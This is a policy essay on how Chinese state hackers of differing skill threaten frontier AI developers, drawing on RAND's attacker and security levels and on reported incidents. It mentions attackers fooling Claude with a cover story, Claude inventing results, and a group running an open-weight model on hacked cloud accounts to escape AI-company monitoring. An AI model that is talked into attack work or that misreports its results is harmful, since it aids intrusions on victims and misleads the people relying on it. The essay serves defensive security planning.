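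Attackers had apparently not fully automated hacking with zero-days by September 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*, reports that Google had not yet seen attackers run an exploit pipeline against real targets without human help, and that it described the change as incremental. That assessment may already be out of date, since Google titled the November 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

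### What the companies miss

AI companies benefit from these reports. A report that Claude can do the work of a team of experienced hackers also advertises Claude, and Anthropic argues that the same abilities make it crucial for defence. But Anthropic also admitted that hackers fooled Claude with a simple cover story and that Claude invented results, which a company that only wanted to impress customers would probably have left out. The factual details therefore seem more reliable than the general claims that hackers no longer need skill, which go beyond what selected cases can support.

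The companies also learn most about careless users. Google recognised the criminals' zero-day as AI-assisted partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and a made-up severity score, which a more careful hacker would have deleted. In Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026), John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said that for every zero-day traceable to AI "there are probably many more out there". Other attackers conceal themselves by using somebody else's account. The French-speaking hacktivist ran his campaign for a month entirely on stolen access keys, so his requests were mixed with the legitimate owners'.

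A hacker who runs a downloaded model on his own machines sends no requests to an AI company. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) describes a variation on this that Google reported in September 2026. Suspected members of UNC6508, a China-linked group that spies on North American research organisations, installed an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) in cloud accounts they had already hacked. The victims paid for the computing power, and no outside AI company could monitor the requests. Only the victims' own security teams could notice the activity, and some of the group's earlier intrusions had gone undetected for more than a year.

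Installing such a model takes ordinary knowledge of cloud systems, so this case is not evidence that UNC6508 is elite. It does show that at least one espionage group probably knows how to keep its AI use out of the companies' records. Groups that care most about secrecy have the strongest reason to do the same, and they will give up less as downloadable models improve. A growing share of the attackers in the companies' records may then be careless, in a hurry or unable to run a good model themselves.

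## How far numbers and rare skill matter against a well-defended target

Most of i-Soon's victims were not hard to get into. A hardened target is an organisation whose defences stop common techniques, so an intruder needs rare skill, an insider or a mistake by the defenders. There is no public data on how often Chinese hackers try to break into hardened targets or how often they succeed. The best substitutes are experts' estimates of what different attackers can do and rough calculations of what extra people add.

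### RAND's scale of attackers

RAND (2024) studied how AI companies could stop attackers from stealing their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. RAND sorted attacks into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and other resources behind them. Each level has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which should stop attacks at that level.

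OC1 is roughly an amateur spending several days and up to $1,000, and OC2 is a capable professional spending several weeks and up to $10,000. The three higher levels matter more for well-defended targets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprinted the definitions and applied them to the theft of AI companies' research ideas.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Other resources | Matching defence |
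|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure. OC3 also includes insiders, who have less money and expertise but good access | SL3 can likely stop crime syndicates and insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading state institutions |
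| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations |

RAND writes more cautiously about SL5, its highest security level. In 2024 it thought nobody could reach that level yet, and that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

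To produce its estimates, RAND interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists, security staff at leading AI companies and two experts on insider threats. It listed 38 routes to a company's model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. The experts scored how feasible each route was for each level of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and revised the scores over several rounds. Most commented on fewer than half of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore set each score by judging where opinion centred rather than by calculating an average.

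Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with only the basic protections of SL1. It also reflects whether the attackers would be willing to use the route, given its cost and risk. The scores are therefore only an indirect guide to what would happen against a hardened target.

Eight of the 38 routes scored 1 for all attackers up to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. A company that had prepared only for criminals might not have thought to defend against these eight. Most of the other 30 must be open to at least some attackers at OC3 or below, because RAND generally listed only routes that somebody had used or that experts thought likely. States have some extra routes, but they share many with less capable attackers.

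RAND estimates that the leading states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Taken literally, 100 OC4 operations would be equivalent to 10,000 people working for a year with a budget of up to $1 billion. The number of operations is plausible, since American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, according to a Washington Post report that RAND cites. RAND doesn't say how many would count as OC4.

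The experts agreed fairly well about what attackers up to OC3 could do, but much less about OC4 and OC5. They disagreed particularly about whether attackers have direct access to large numbers of zero-days, the area where elite researchers would matter most. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Secrecy probably explains part of the disagreement, since many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

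### Where the Chinese evidence fits

Because the scale rates operations, the same hackers can appear at several levels. RAND rates untargeted or low-priority attacks at OC2 even when capable groups carry them out. Chengdu 404's cryptocurrency mining and mass use of public exploits fit that description. Its supply-chain attack through a European communications provider fits OC3 or perhaps a higher level.

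Most of i-Soon's jobs probably fall between OC2 and OC3. Its hacking teams worked for dozens of customers, and it could not regularly spend more on a job than the job earned, which was tens of thousands of dollars for a stolen inbox. Two-factor authentication helped an American trade agency keep out a former i-Soon employee, and RAND expects even an SL1 target to require it.

The break-ins that Xu Zewei allegedly carried out for the Shanghai bureau are harder to classify. They may have needed few people, but the bureau could provide legal cover, choose the targets and possibly supply the exploit. Such state support is part of what separates OC4 from OC3.

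Volt Typhoon, Storm-0558 and the BRICKSTORM intrusions are better candidates for OC4. Their sponsors apparently paid skilled people to stay in networks for years, or to study login systems for more than a decade. The budgets are unknown, so some of this work could be part of a larger OC5 effort.

An elite researcher does not fit neatly on RAND's scale. If he worked alone for two months on an ordinary salary, his time and budget would suggest OC2, but his expertise might match OC5. RAND combined funding, expertise, staff and access into one measure to make rough comparisons possible, so the scale is also a poor fit for ten ordinary operators with one exceptional exploit. The exploit might get them through the first layer of an SL3 defence, but RAND tells defenders at SL3 to assume that attackers may have zero-days and to have a second, independent layer of security.

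### Three hundred ordinary attempts or one elite attempt

RAND points out that across many operations, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the chance that any particular one does. How much higher depends on why the attempts fail. The following figures are invented to illustrate this and are not estimates of real risk.

Suppose ordinary operators make 300 attempts on a hardened target, each with a 0.1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.999^300, or about 74%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 26%.

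Now suppose that ordinary methods can work only if the target has a certain gap, such as a forgotten server that nobody has updated. There is a 1% chance that the gap exists, and if it does, each attempt has a 10% chance of finding and using it. A single attempt still has a 0.1% chance of success, but no number of attempts can raise the total above 1%, because there is a 99% chance that the target has no such gap.

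| Number of ordinary attempts | Chance of at least one success if attempts are independent | Chance if all attempts depend on the same gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 3% | just under 1% |
| 300 | 26% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 1% |

An elite team that can make its own way in, for example with a zero-day, might have a 30% chance of success in one attempt. Ordinary operators would need 357 independent attempts, each with about a 0.1% chance of success, to match that. If all those attempts depended on the same gap in the target's defenses, no number of them would be enough.

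The comparison depends on the figures assumed. If each ordinary attempt had a 0.01% chance, 300 independent attempts would have only a 3% chance of at least one success. If the elite team's chance were 10%, the 300 attempts at 0.1% would be more likely to succeed. Outsiders can't estimate these chances well because attackers and victims rarely publish failures.

On any given day, attempts on a hardened target are probably closer to the second case. Ordinary operators tend to use similar methods, so a defence that stops one often stops the rest. RAND's SL2, for example, includes hardware security keys for sensitive access. Attackers then can't get in with stolen passwords alone, whether they have one or 300.

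Over months, however, gaps open and close. Employees change settings, and software makers announce new flaws that take time to fix. If the target has a fresh 1% chance of a gap each month, and the attackers always find it in time, their chance of getting in is about 11% over one year and 30% over three. Three years of checking would equal the one elite attempt. A large workforce helps because somebody can always be checking.

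Numbers also help attackers who don't mind which organisation they get into. If 50 targets each have an independent 1% chance of having a gap, the chance that at least one of them has a gap is nearly 40%.

Many security gaps come from ordinary mistakes. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even amateur (OC1) attackers could exploit exposed login details, wrong settings and former employees. They attributed this mainly to human and organisational failures by the defenders, not to the attackers' skill. An amateur could therefore still get into an organisation that has excellent protection against zero-days.

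Failed attempts can also make later ones harder. A security team that notices 50 phishing emails may tighten its defences before the next one arrives, and a more skilled group that tries a week later will find the staff more alert.

If AI lets each operator supervise ten times as many attempts, as GTG-1002's use of Claude suggests it might, the total number of attempts could rise from 300 to 3,000. That would make success almost certain if the attempts were independent, but would make no noticeable difference if they all depended on the same gap. AI that finds new flaws is more dangerous to a hardened target because it raises the chance that there is a gap the attackers can use.

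Repetition also matters at higher levels. SL4 should stop "most" standard OC4 operations. If "most" means 80%, and the results are independent, three operations would have a 49% chance of at least one success.

### What a larger workforce does to the best person in it

A larger workforce is also more likely to include someone exceptional. If skill follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), about one person in 740 is more than three standard deviations above average, and about one in 32,000 is more than four above.

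The best person in a random group of 1,000 would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best in a group of 100,000 about 4.4. Hiring a hundred times as many people therefore raises the skill of the best one by little more than one standard deviation.

But the expected number of people above any fixed bar grows a hundredfold. With the bar at three standard deviations above the mean, it rises from about one to 135, and at four, from 0.03 to three. If a break-in requires one person above the higher bar, the small group has about a 3% chance of having one and the large group about a 96% chance. If the lower bar is enough, the small group probably has someone too, but the large group can staff many more operations at once.

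The uncertainty about how many hackers China has matters little for how skilled its best hacker is. RAND took Wray's remark about outnumbering the FBI to imply more than 175,000 hackers, over three times the 50,000 that his later staffing figure implies. In this model, using the larger number raises the best hacker's skill by less than a third of a standard deviation.

Extreme talent may be more common than a bell curve predicts. Yuki Chen made a quarter of the Chinese reports to Microsoft, which suggests this, though the number of reports is not a direct measure of skill. If each extra standard deviation of skill tripled what a person could produce, the best of 100,000 people would produce roughly 3.5 times as much as the best of 1,000. If instead the share of people above a given level of output fell by only three quarters each time that level doubled, the best person in the larger group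 would typically produce ten times as much.

How the state recruits could matter more than the shape of the curve. The calculation assumes that the state hires at random. If it has already hired the best 1,000 of 100,000 possible recruits, hiring the other 99,000 won't give it a better top operator. A small PLA research unit that can choose from all of China's computer science graduates might have a better top researcher than a much larger group of contractors. If the most talented people prefer well-paid, lawful jobs, a hiring drive may add thousands of operators but no elite researchers.

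The state also has to identify its best people. Suppose it uses a test that correlates 0.5 with real skill. The top scorer among 100,000 people would on average be only about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean in real skill, well below the most skilled of 1,000 randomly chosen people. Exploit contests are therefore valuable to the state even apart from the exploits, because a contestant who breaks into an iPhone has shown that he can do it.

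The model so far uses a single number for skill, but finding flaws, building tools, staying unnoticed and planning are different abilities. If they were unrelated, about 2,300 people in 100,000 would be more than two standard deviations above average at each one, and there would be only about a 3% chance that anyone in the 100,000 was that good at all four. These abilities are probably correlated to some extent, so all-rounders should be more common than that. But a state that can put specialists into teams doesn't need many all-rounders, and a large workforce gives it more specialists to choose from.

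### Elite time is scarce

A state with excellent researchers still has to decide what they work on. Suppose it has 20 of them, and getting into a hardened target takes four of them a year. It can then attack five such targets a year, whether it employs 1,000 ordinary operators or 100,000. Four people working on an AI company all year can't also work on iPhones or a foreign navy's networks. A hardened target's safety therefore depends partly on what else the state wants.

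Reusing exploits makes this limit less strict. RAND distinguishes flaws that matter to one target from flaws in widely used products, which are harder to find and more valuable. States invest heavily in flaws in common products because they can use them in many operations. In 2024 Dutch intelligence revealed that Chinese hackers had used a flaw in FortiGate firewalls to enter a defence ministry network. A later investigation found that the same campaign had infected at least 20,000 FortiGate systems worldwide, according to The Record's *China’s cyber capabilities now equal to the US, warns Dutch intelligence*. If finding the flaw and building the exploit had taken one person a year, or about 2,000 working hours, that would be six minutes per system.

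RAND cautions against judging an attack by what it would cost from scratch. For example, an exploit for the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has it can use it again for much less, though each use risks revealing it. An organisation with a widely used firewall may therefore face an exploit that the state developed for another target. If an organisation exposes very little common software to the internet, attackers are more likely to have to spend elite operators' time on that target alone. Reducing what attackers can reach is the main theme of RAND's SL3.

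Extra layers of defence also use up elite operators' time. RAND recommends two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an elite team had an even chance of getting past each layer, it would get through two layers 25% of the time, four 6% of the time and eight 0.4% of the time. Real layers are seldom fully independent. In one case, a single firewall gave Volt Typhoon access to nearly all of a victim's network.

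### The Dutch view that China has caught up

In April 2026 the Dutch military intelligence service, the MIVD, said in its public annual report, *Openbaar jaarverslag 2025*, that China is now probably on an equal footing with the United States in offensive cyber capabilities. It partly credits the PLA's 2024 reorganisation, which brought technical capabilities together. The MIVD says this allowed Chinese hackers to keep changing their tools and infrastructure during 2025 and to respond flexibly to new opportunities.

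The MIVD also found that several parts of one PLA unit were competing to find vulnerabilities in the same type of edge device. This is good evidence that the PLA looks for flaws itself and does not rely entirely on the civilian researchers in Benincasa's account. The competition could mean that the PLA has researchers to spare, or that it is wasting scarce ones on duplicate work.

The report doesn't explain how the MIVD compared the two countries. It could have considered staff, exploits, successful operations or some combination. The defence minister's later answers to written questions from members of parliament about the report, published in Vaste commissie voor Defensie's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), don't explain the comparison either. The service may have strong secret evidence, but it also has an interest in stressing the threat, because its director calls for a new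 intelligence law in the report's foreword.

Other Western agencies have been more reserved. The Record notes that the American intelligence community's 2025 threat assessment described China's cyber capabilities as formidable but did not declare parity. In May 2026 Anne Keast-Butler, director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, warned of a "narrowing window" for the West to keep its superiority over China, according to Small Wars Journal's *China's Telecom Forward Base* (2026). Her warning implies that the West is still ahead, though she was speaking about emerging technologies as well as hacking.

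Some public evidence supports the view that China improved in 2025. Google found that China-linked groups doubled their use of zero-days that year, and Recorded Future's count also doubled, from five to ten. But a rise from such a low number is weak evidence of parity with the United States, whose operations rarely appear in public counts.

Even if the MIVD is right, parity between countries is weak evidence of how skill is distributed within them. China could match the United States with more people, better exploits or closer cooperation between its agencies and companies. If the United States can carry out OC5 operations, the judgement makes it likely that China can too, but it isn't evidence of how many people in China have the necessary skill or how many hardened targets they could attack in a year.

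The MIVD thinks defenders probably detect and stop only a limited share of Chinese operations against Dutch interests. It also distinguishes groups that persistently target the European Union and NATO from groups that exploit whatever vulnerable networks they find. Good defences may send the opportunists elsewhere, but the persistent groups will probably still be trying when the next weakness appears.

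## What the mix means for frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models and methods took years and billions of dollars to develop, so Chinese intelligence has good reason to assign some of its best hackers to stealing them. But the publicly known attempts look like the work of more ordinary hackers.

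### Phishing in and around the companies

In May 2024 a source that OpenAI considered credible warned the company that SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese group, was emailing malware to some OpenAI employees at their work and personal addresses. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes how the sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a file called "some problems.zip". Anyone who opened the contents would have seen a list of error messages while malware called SugarGh0st installed itself in the background. The malware would have let the hackers run commands on the machine, take screenshots and copy data.

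OpenAI's security systems kept the emails out of employees' work inboxes. The company's account is less clear about the emails sent to personal addresses, which an employer's filters don't normally cover. OpenAI also found ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure as the phishing campaign. Their users asked how people build internet-wide scanners, how to find servers that still had the Log4j flaw, and what to name an attachment so that it wouldn't be blocked. These sound like questions from people still learning to hack, though a skilled hacker might ask them to save time.

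In February 2026, a group that the security company Proofpoint calls TA419 posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an AI policy analyst at an American think tank for feedback on the military use of Claude (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). From July the group posed as Lynne Parker, a former senior White House technology official, and later as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. It invited experts to join an invented advisory committee or help with a Senate report on export controls. The group sent a link only to people who replied to a harmless first email.

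The link led to a fake Microsoft login page that could defeat ordinary two-factor authentication. Mascellino (2026) explains in *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* that the page forwarded the victim's password and one-time code to Microsoft in real time. The login succeeded, and the hackers kept the session cookie, a piece of data that proves to a website that a user has already logged in. They built the page from a free kit and added a module that tracked each victim's progress and ticked "Keep me signed in". The attack required some programming and good research into whom the victims would trust, but no unknown software flaw. Proofpoint recommends passkeys, which work only on the real website and so should stop this attack.

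TA419 approached fewer than ten people in the AI campaigns. Proofpoint thinks the hackers wanted to learn how the United States makes AI policy rather than steal technology. Neither Stan nor Mascellino reports whether anyone lost an account.

At least one earlier intruder reportedly got further. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a mid-2026 essay, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. The essay does not link the hacker to China.

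This thin record is weak evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen little. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a company has more reason to publicise a phishing email it blocked than a theft it missed. If intruders got into an AI company in December 2026 and stayed for 393 days, the average for BRICKSTORM intrusions, the company would not notice until about January 2028.

### Which attackers the companies promise to stop

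In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic set out to check whether its ASL-3 security standard left it "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal model weights. Contractors are hard to classify under that test. i-Soon, for example, worked for the Chinese state but used phishing and borrowed tools, as criminals do. Defences that stop a criminal gang should also stop most of what i-Soon did. They might do little against Storm-0558, the group that used forged authentication tokens to get into American officials' email.

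In early versions of its policy, Anthropic also promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that system with one that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the level meant to stop most standard state operations, for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons and for models that could automate AI research. But this is a recommendation to the industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" such recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful companies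 paused and others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does promise to delay development if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors and can't yet make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained.

In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic says it currently aims to be highly protected against attempts by "most attackers" to steal weights, but can't assure any particular level of protection against future attackers. "Most attackers" is not very informative here, because most people who hack for China are probably fairly ordinary operators. A company could stop nearly all of them and still be vulnerable to the few teams most likely to succeed.

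OpenAI and Google DeepMind had promised less by 2025, according to *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* by Sella Nevo, a co-author of both RAND studies of AI security. Nevo found that DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 is too weak to stop crime syndicates or insiders. OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that would make chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have strengthened their policies since.

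*Closing the AI Security Gap* quotes a later stage of OpenAI's framework, which requires extra security during development for any model that has reached, or that OpenAI expects to reach, its "Critical" level of capability. This applies even if OpenAI never releases the model. This is a good principle, because a company's most capable models are often ones outsiders haven't seen. But the essay calls the details vague or missing, and the quoted passage doesn't specify which attackers the extra security should stop.

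The same essay estimates that leading developers' actual security is roughly equivalent to SL3, which is not meant to stop leading states. It does not explain the basis for this estimate. It credits Anthropic with progress towards SL4, including limits on how much data can leave the network and a rule that only approved programs may run on certain systems.

If the estimate is right, a company like i-Soon would usually fail against these developers, while groups like those behind Volt Typhoon and BRICKSTORM would have a realistic chance. Given how many OC4 operations RAND thinks a leading state can carry out each year, it would be surprising if China never used one against a frontier AI developer.

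### What it would take to stop the best

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project, published a first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. SL5 is the highest level on RAND's scale. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI for their contributions, but this does not mean that either company endorses the draft.

A developer that followed the draft would build and use its most sensitive models on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. It would keep the weights there in separate enclaves that run only tested and signed code. Each enclave would have to fit inside a single facility and have a physical limit on how fast data could leave it.

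The speed limit could help even if every other defence failed. An intruder could copy one terabyte of model weights in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but would need about three months at one megabit per second. Without such a limit, the weights' size alone offers little protection, since i-Soon's sample of data from one Kazakh phone company was almost as large.

These measures would also hinder the developer's own work. A company training one model across several enclaves might have to carry encrypted disks between buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that such training may be infeasible. Staff would work in facilities that follow American government standards for handling secret intelligence. People with unescorted access would need the strictest of five levels of vetting and have to work in pairs.

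Some of the technology and powers the draft requires don't exist yet, or at least private companies don't have them. Current AI chips offer only part of the protection it asks for, and their makers don't claim the chips can withstand physical attack. Nobody has a dependable way to detect training data that a capable enemy has poisoned. The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government help.

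Air-gapping the model weights would change which skills attackers need. A zero-day in a firewall is much less useful if the firewall doesn't lead to the weights. Attackers would instead need an employee, a supplier or physical access, and getting those is traditional intelligence work. If China has a shortage of elite vulnerability researchers, that shortage would then protect the developer much less.

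### Model weights

Model weights are large files that a company can keep in a few known places, so they are easier to guard than most of what it owns. An ordinary operator could still steal them if the company made a serious mistake, such as leaving a spare copy on a poorly protected server or letting a single administrator's stolen login give access to everything.

Without such a mistake, the thief probably needs rare skill or an insider. Even if a zero-day got him past the first layer of an SL3 defence, he would still have to get through the second, learn how the company's internal systems work, and move a very large file without setting off an alarm. The closest publicly known precedent is probably Storm-0558's use of the stolen Microsoft key.

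Someone who stole a model's weights could immediately use and adapt the model without doing the original research. Studying the weights may also reveal some of the developer's methods for building it.

### Research know-how

Know-how is harder to protect than weights. It includes the techniques and design choices that make models more capable or cheaper to train, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. These exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some are short enough for a researcher to reveal in an overheard phone call, while others fill tens of thousands of lines of code.

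In 2025, the RAND researchers consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways to steal such insights. Six were additions to RAND's list for weights, including coaxing information out of staff in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts rated human intelligence threats and other risks from people and processes as highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs (OC1) to the best-resourced states (OC5). They worried most about human intelligence, including employees who talk too much at conferences and parties.

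RAND combined the experts' yes-or-no judgements on whether each route was feasible into a five-point scale, so the scores don't measure how much a thief would get. An amateur who buys a researcher a drink might learn one useful trick, while an intelligence service could cultivate several researchers for years and combine what each one said with stolen documents.

Ordinary operators can probably steal some know-how, since much of it passes through the kinds of email and messaging systems that contractors routinely break into. But they may not recognise what is valuable. Xu Zewei's alleged supervisors in Shanghai solved a similar problem by telling him which virologists' mailboxes to open. An officer who wanted AI research could ask a Chinese AI specialist for a list of names.

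Rare skill matters more if the thief wants to keep stealing. Some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks before somebody else discovers them or finds a better method, so continuing access is worth more than one large theft. Staying undetected in a well-defended network for a year takes the kind of patience the BRICKSTORM intruders showed.

Stolen know-how is also less useful than stolen weights to a buyer who lacks computing power and good engineers. But China has several companies that train advanced models, and a more efficient training method could help them make up for having fewer or worse chips.

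### Staff accounts

Ordinary operators are often good enough to break into staff accounts. Citizen Lab's *Tall Tales* (2026) describes a China-linked group that probably only breaks into email accounts, possibly under a contract, while others carry out the later surveillance and harassment. The group is not known to have targeted AI companies, but the same arrangement would work against one. A contractor could collect logins, and a more skilled team could take over once a login proved useful.

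A large staff gives attackers many chances. If each of 1,000 employees independently had a 0.2% chance of falling for a convincing fake in a given year, there would be an 86% chance that at least one did. These figures are invented, but they show why a company should not rely on its employees' alertness. Passkeys help everyone, but they don't protect a researcher's home computer or stop someone from using his name to deceive other people, as TA419 did with the Anthropic employee.

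The damage a stolen account can do depends on what its owner can access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat compartmentalisation as the central principle for protecting know-how, meaning that each person has access only to what their work requires. They warn that a company's own AI tools can undermine this. A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might show an employee material they aren't permitted to see. An intruder using that employee's login could question the assistant too, and might learn in an afternoon what would otherwise take weeks to find.

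### Suppliers

According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a group of unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. This happened on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its programme for releasing the model to a limited number of users. The essay doesn't identify the group, link it to a state or suggest that it copied the weights.

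The incident is still a serious warning, because Anthropic considered this model nearly as good as the best human researchers at finding and exploiting software flaws. An ordinary operator who could use it for a few weeks might not need to ask his contacts for exploits. Access to a model is less valuable than a copy of its weights, since the company can monitor requests and cut off access. But access could be enough for a contractor with a list of targets.

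Anthropic also leaked information by accident twice in March 2026. A misconfigured website system revealed information about Mythos Preview early, and the company exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. These lapses don't show how well Anthropic guards its model weights, which may have much stronger defences.

Some attacks through suppliers require skill. RAND's experts thought that even amateurs could tamper with the free software components that most AI development depends on, but that compromising hardware would be much harder for low-level attackers. Chengdu 404's alleged attack through a European communications provider falls somewhere between the two in difficulty. An AI developer with excellent security could still be attacked in the same way through a law firm, a software provider or a data centre operator.

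### Copying without breaking in

A competitor can also imitate a model by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of doing this through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They allegedly used intermediaries called "transfer stations" to get around American companies' bans on users in China. Distillation requires no intrusion or elite hackers, but it can't copy a model that its developer keeps entirely to itself, so hackers still have a reason to break in and steal those models.

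### Fix the basics or prepare for the best attackers?

People who work on AI security disagree about how developers should divide their effort between fixing ordinary weaknesses now and building defences against the few best attackers.

Basic security is worth doing partly because exposed passwords, wrong settings and careless suppliers let in the many ordinary operators and are just as useful to elite ones. A company wastes its money on a shielded vault for its weights if it leaves a spare copy on a normal server. Much of the basic work is also affordable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think developers can probably start right away on the measures up to their third security level, while the fourth and fifth would require restrictions on researchers' travel and communications that could change how a company operates.

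Anthropic faced this choice in May 2026. It had planned to finish the first phase of a small prototype of working under extreme security that month because, according to its *Previous goals*, it might one day be a target of "the world's best-resourced attackers". Instead, it postponed the deadline to the end of September and moved the people and resources to a broad programme of smaller improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. It now aims to complete a strong majority of the smaller improvements by July 2027.

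Those who want to start on SL5 immediately point out that companies need years to build secure buildings and vet staff, and that chip makers need years to design new security features into their products. Thiergart and colleagues therefore devote their first draft to the slowest items, so that developers have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the goal as letting American developers switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Nevo also argues for creating the option now without necessarily using it, and wants the American government to pay for pilot facilities and eventually a highly secure data centre, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

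Companies have weak incentives to pay for this themselves. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that each extra layer of protection costs more than the last, and that much of the benefit goes to society rather than the company. A developer that spends heavily on security may also fall behind competitors that don't. SL5 also requires some things only a government can provide, such as counterintelligence support against foreign infiltration.

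The distribution of skill among Chinese hackers supports starting both kinds of work. Good basic security stops most ordinary operators and forces the state to use its scarce elite ones, which may be enough to protect a company that the state has only a mild interest in stealing from. Frontier AI developers can't count on that, because few commercial targets are as valuable. They are among the most likely to attract China's best teams, and a shortage of such teams would protect other companies first.

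Basic security should still come first where it competes with stronger protections for the same engineers, because strong isolation is of little use without it. But a company can choose a building site, negotiate with chip makers and begin vetting staff without taking many engineers away from ordinary repairs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly recommend that companies that may eventually need the highest levels of security plan the slow items now, even if they won't finish them for years.

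Anthropic has made some progress on both. By October 2026 it had built prototype environments to measure how much extreme security would reduce productivity, but it had done little work on the physical controls. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. It thinks its AI could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If that happens and SL5 is ready on the task force's schedule, developers will have such models for at least a year before they can protect them from the most capable attackers.
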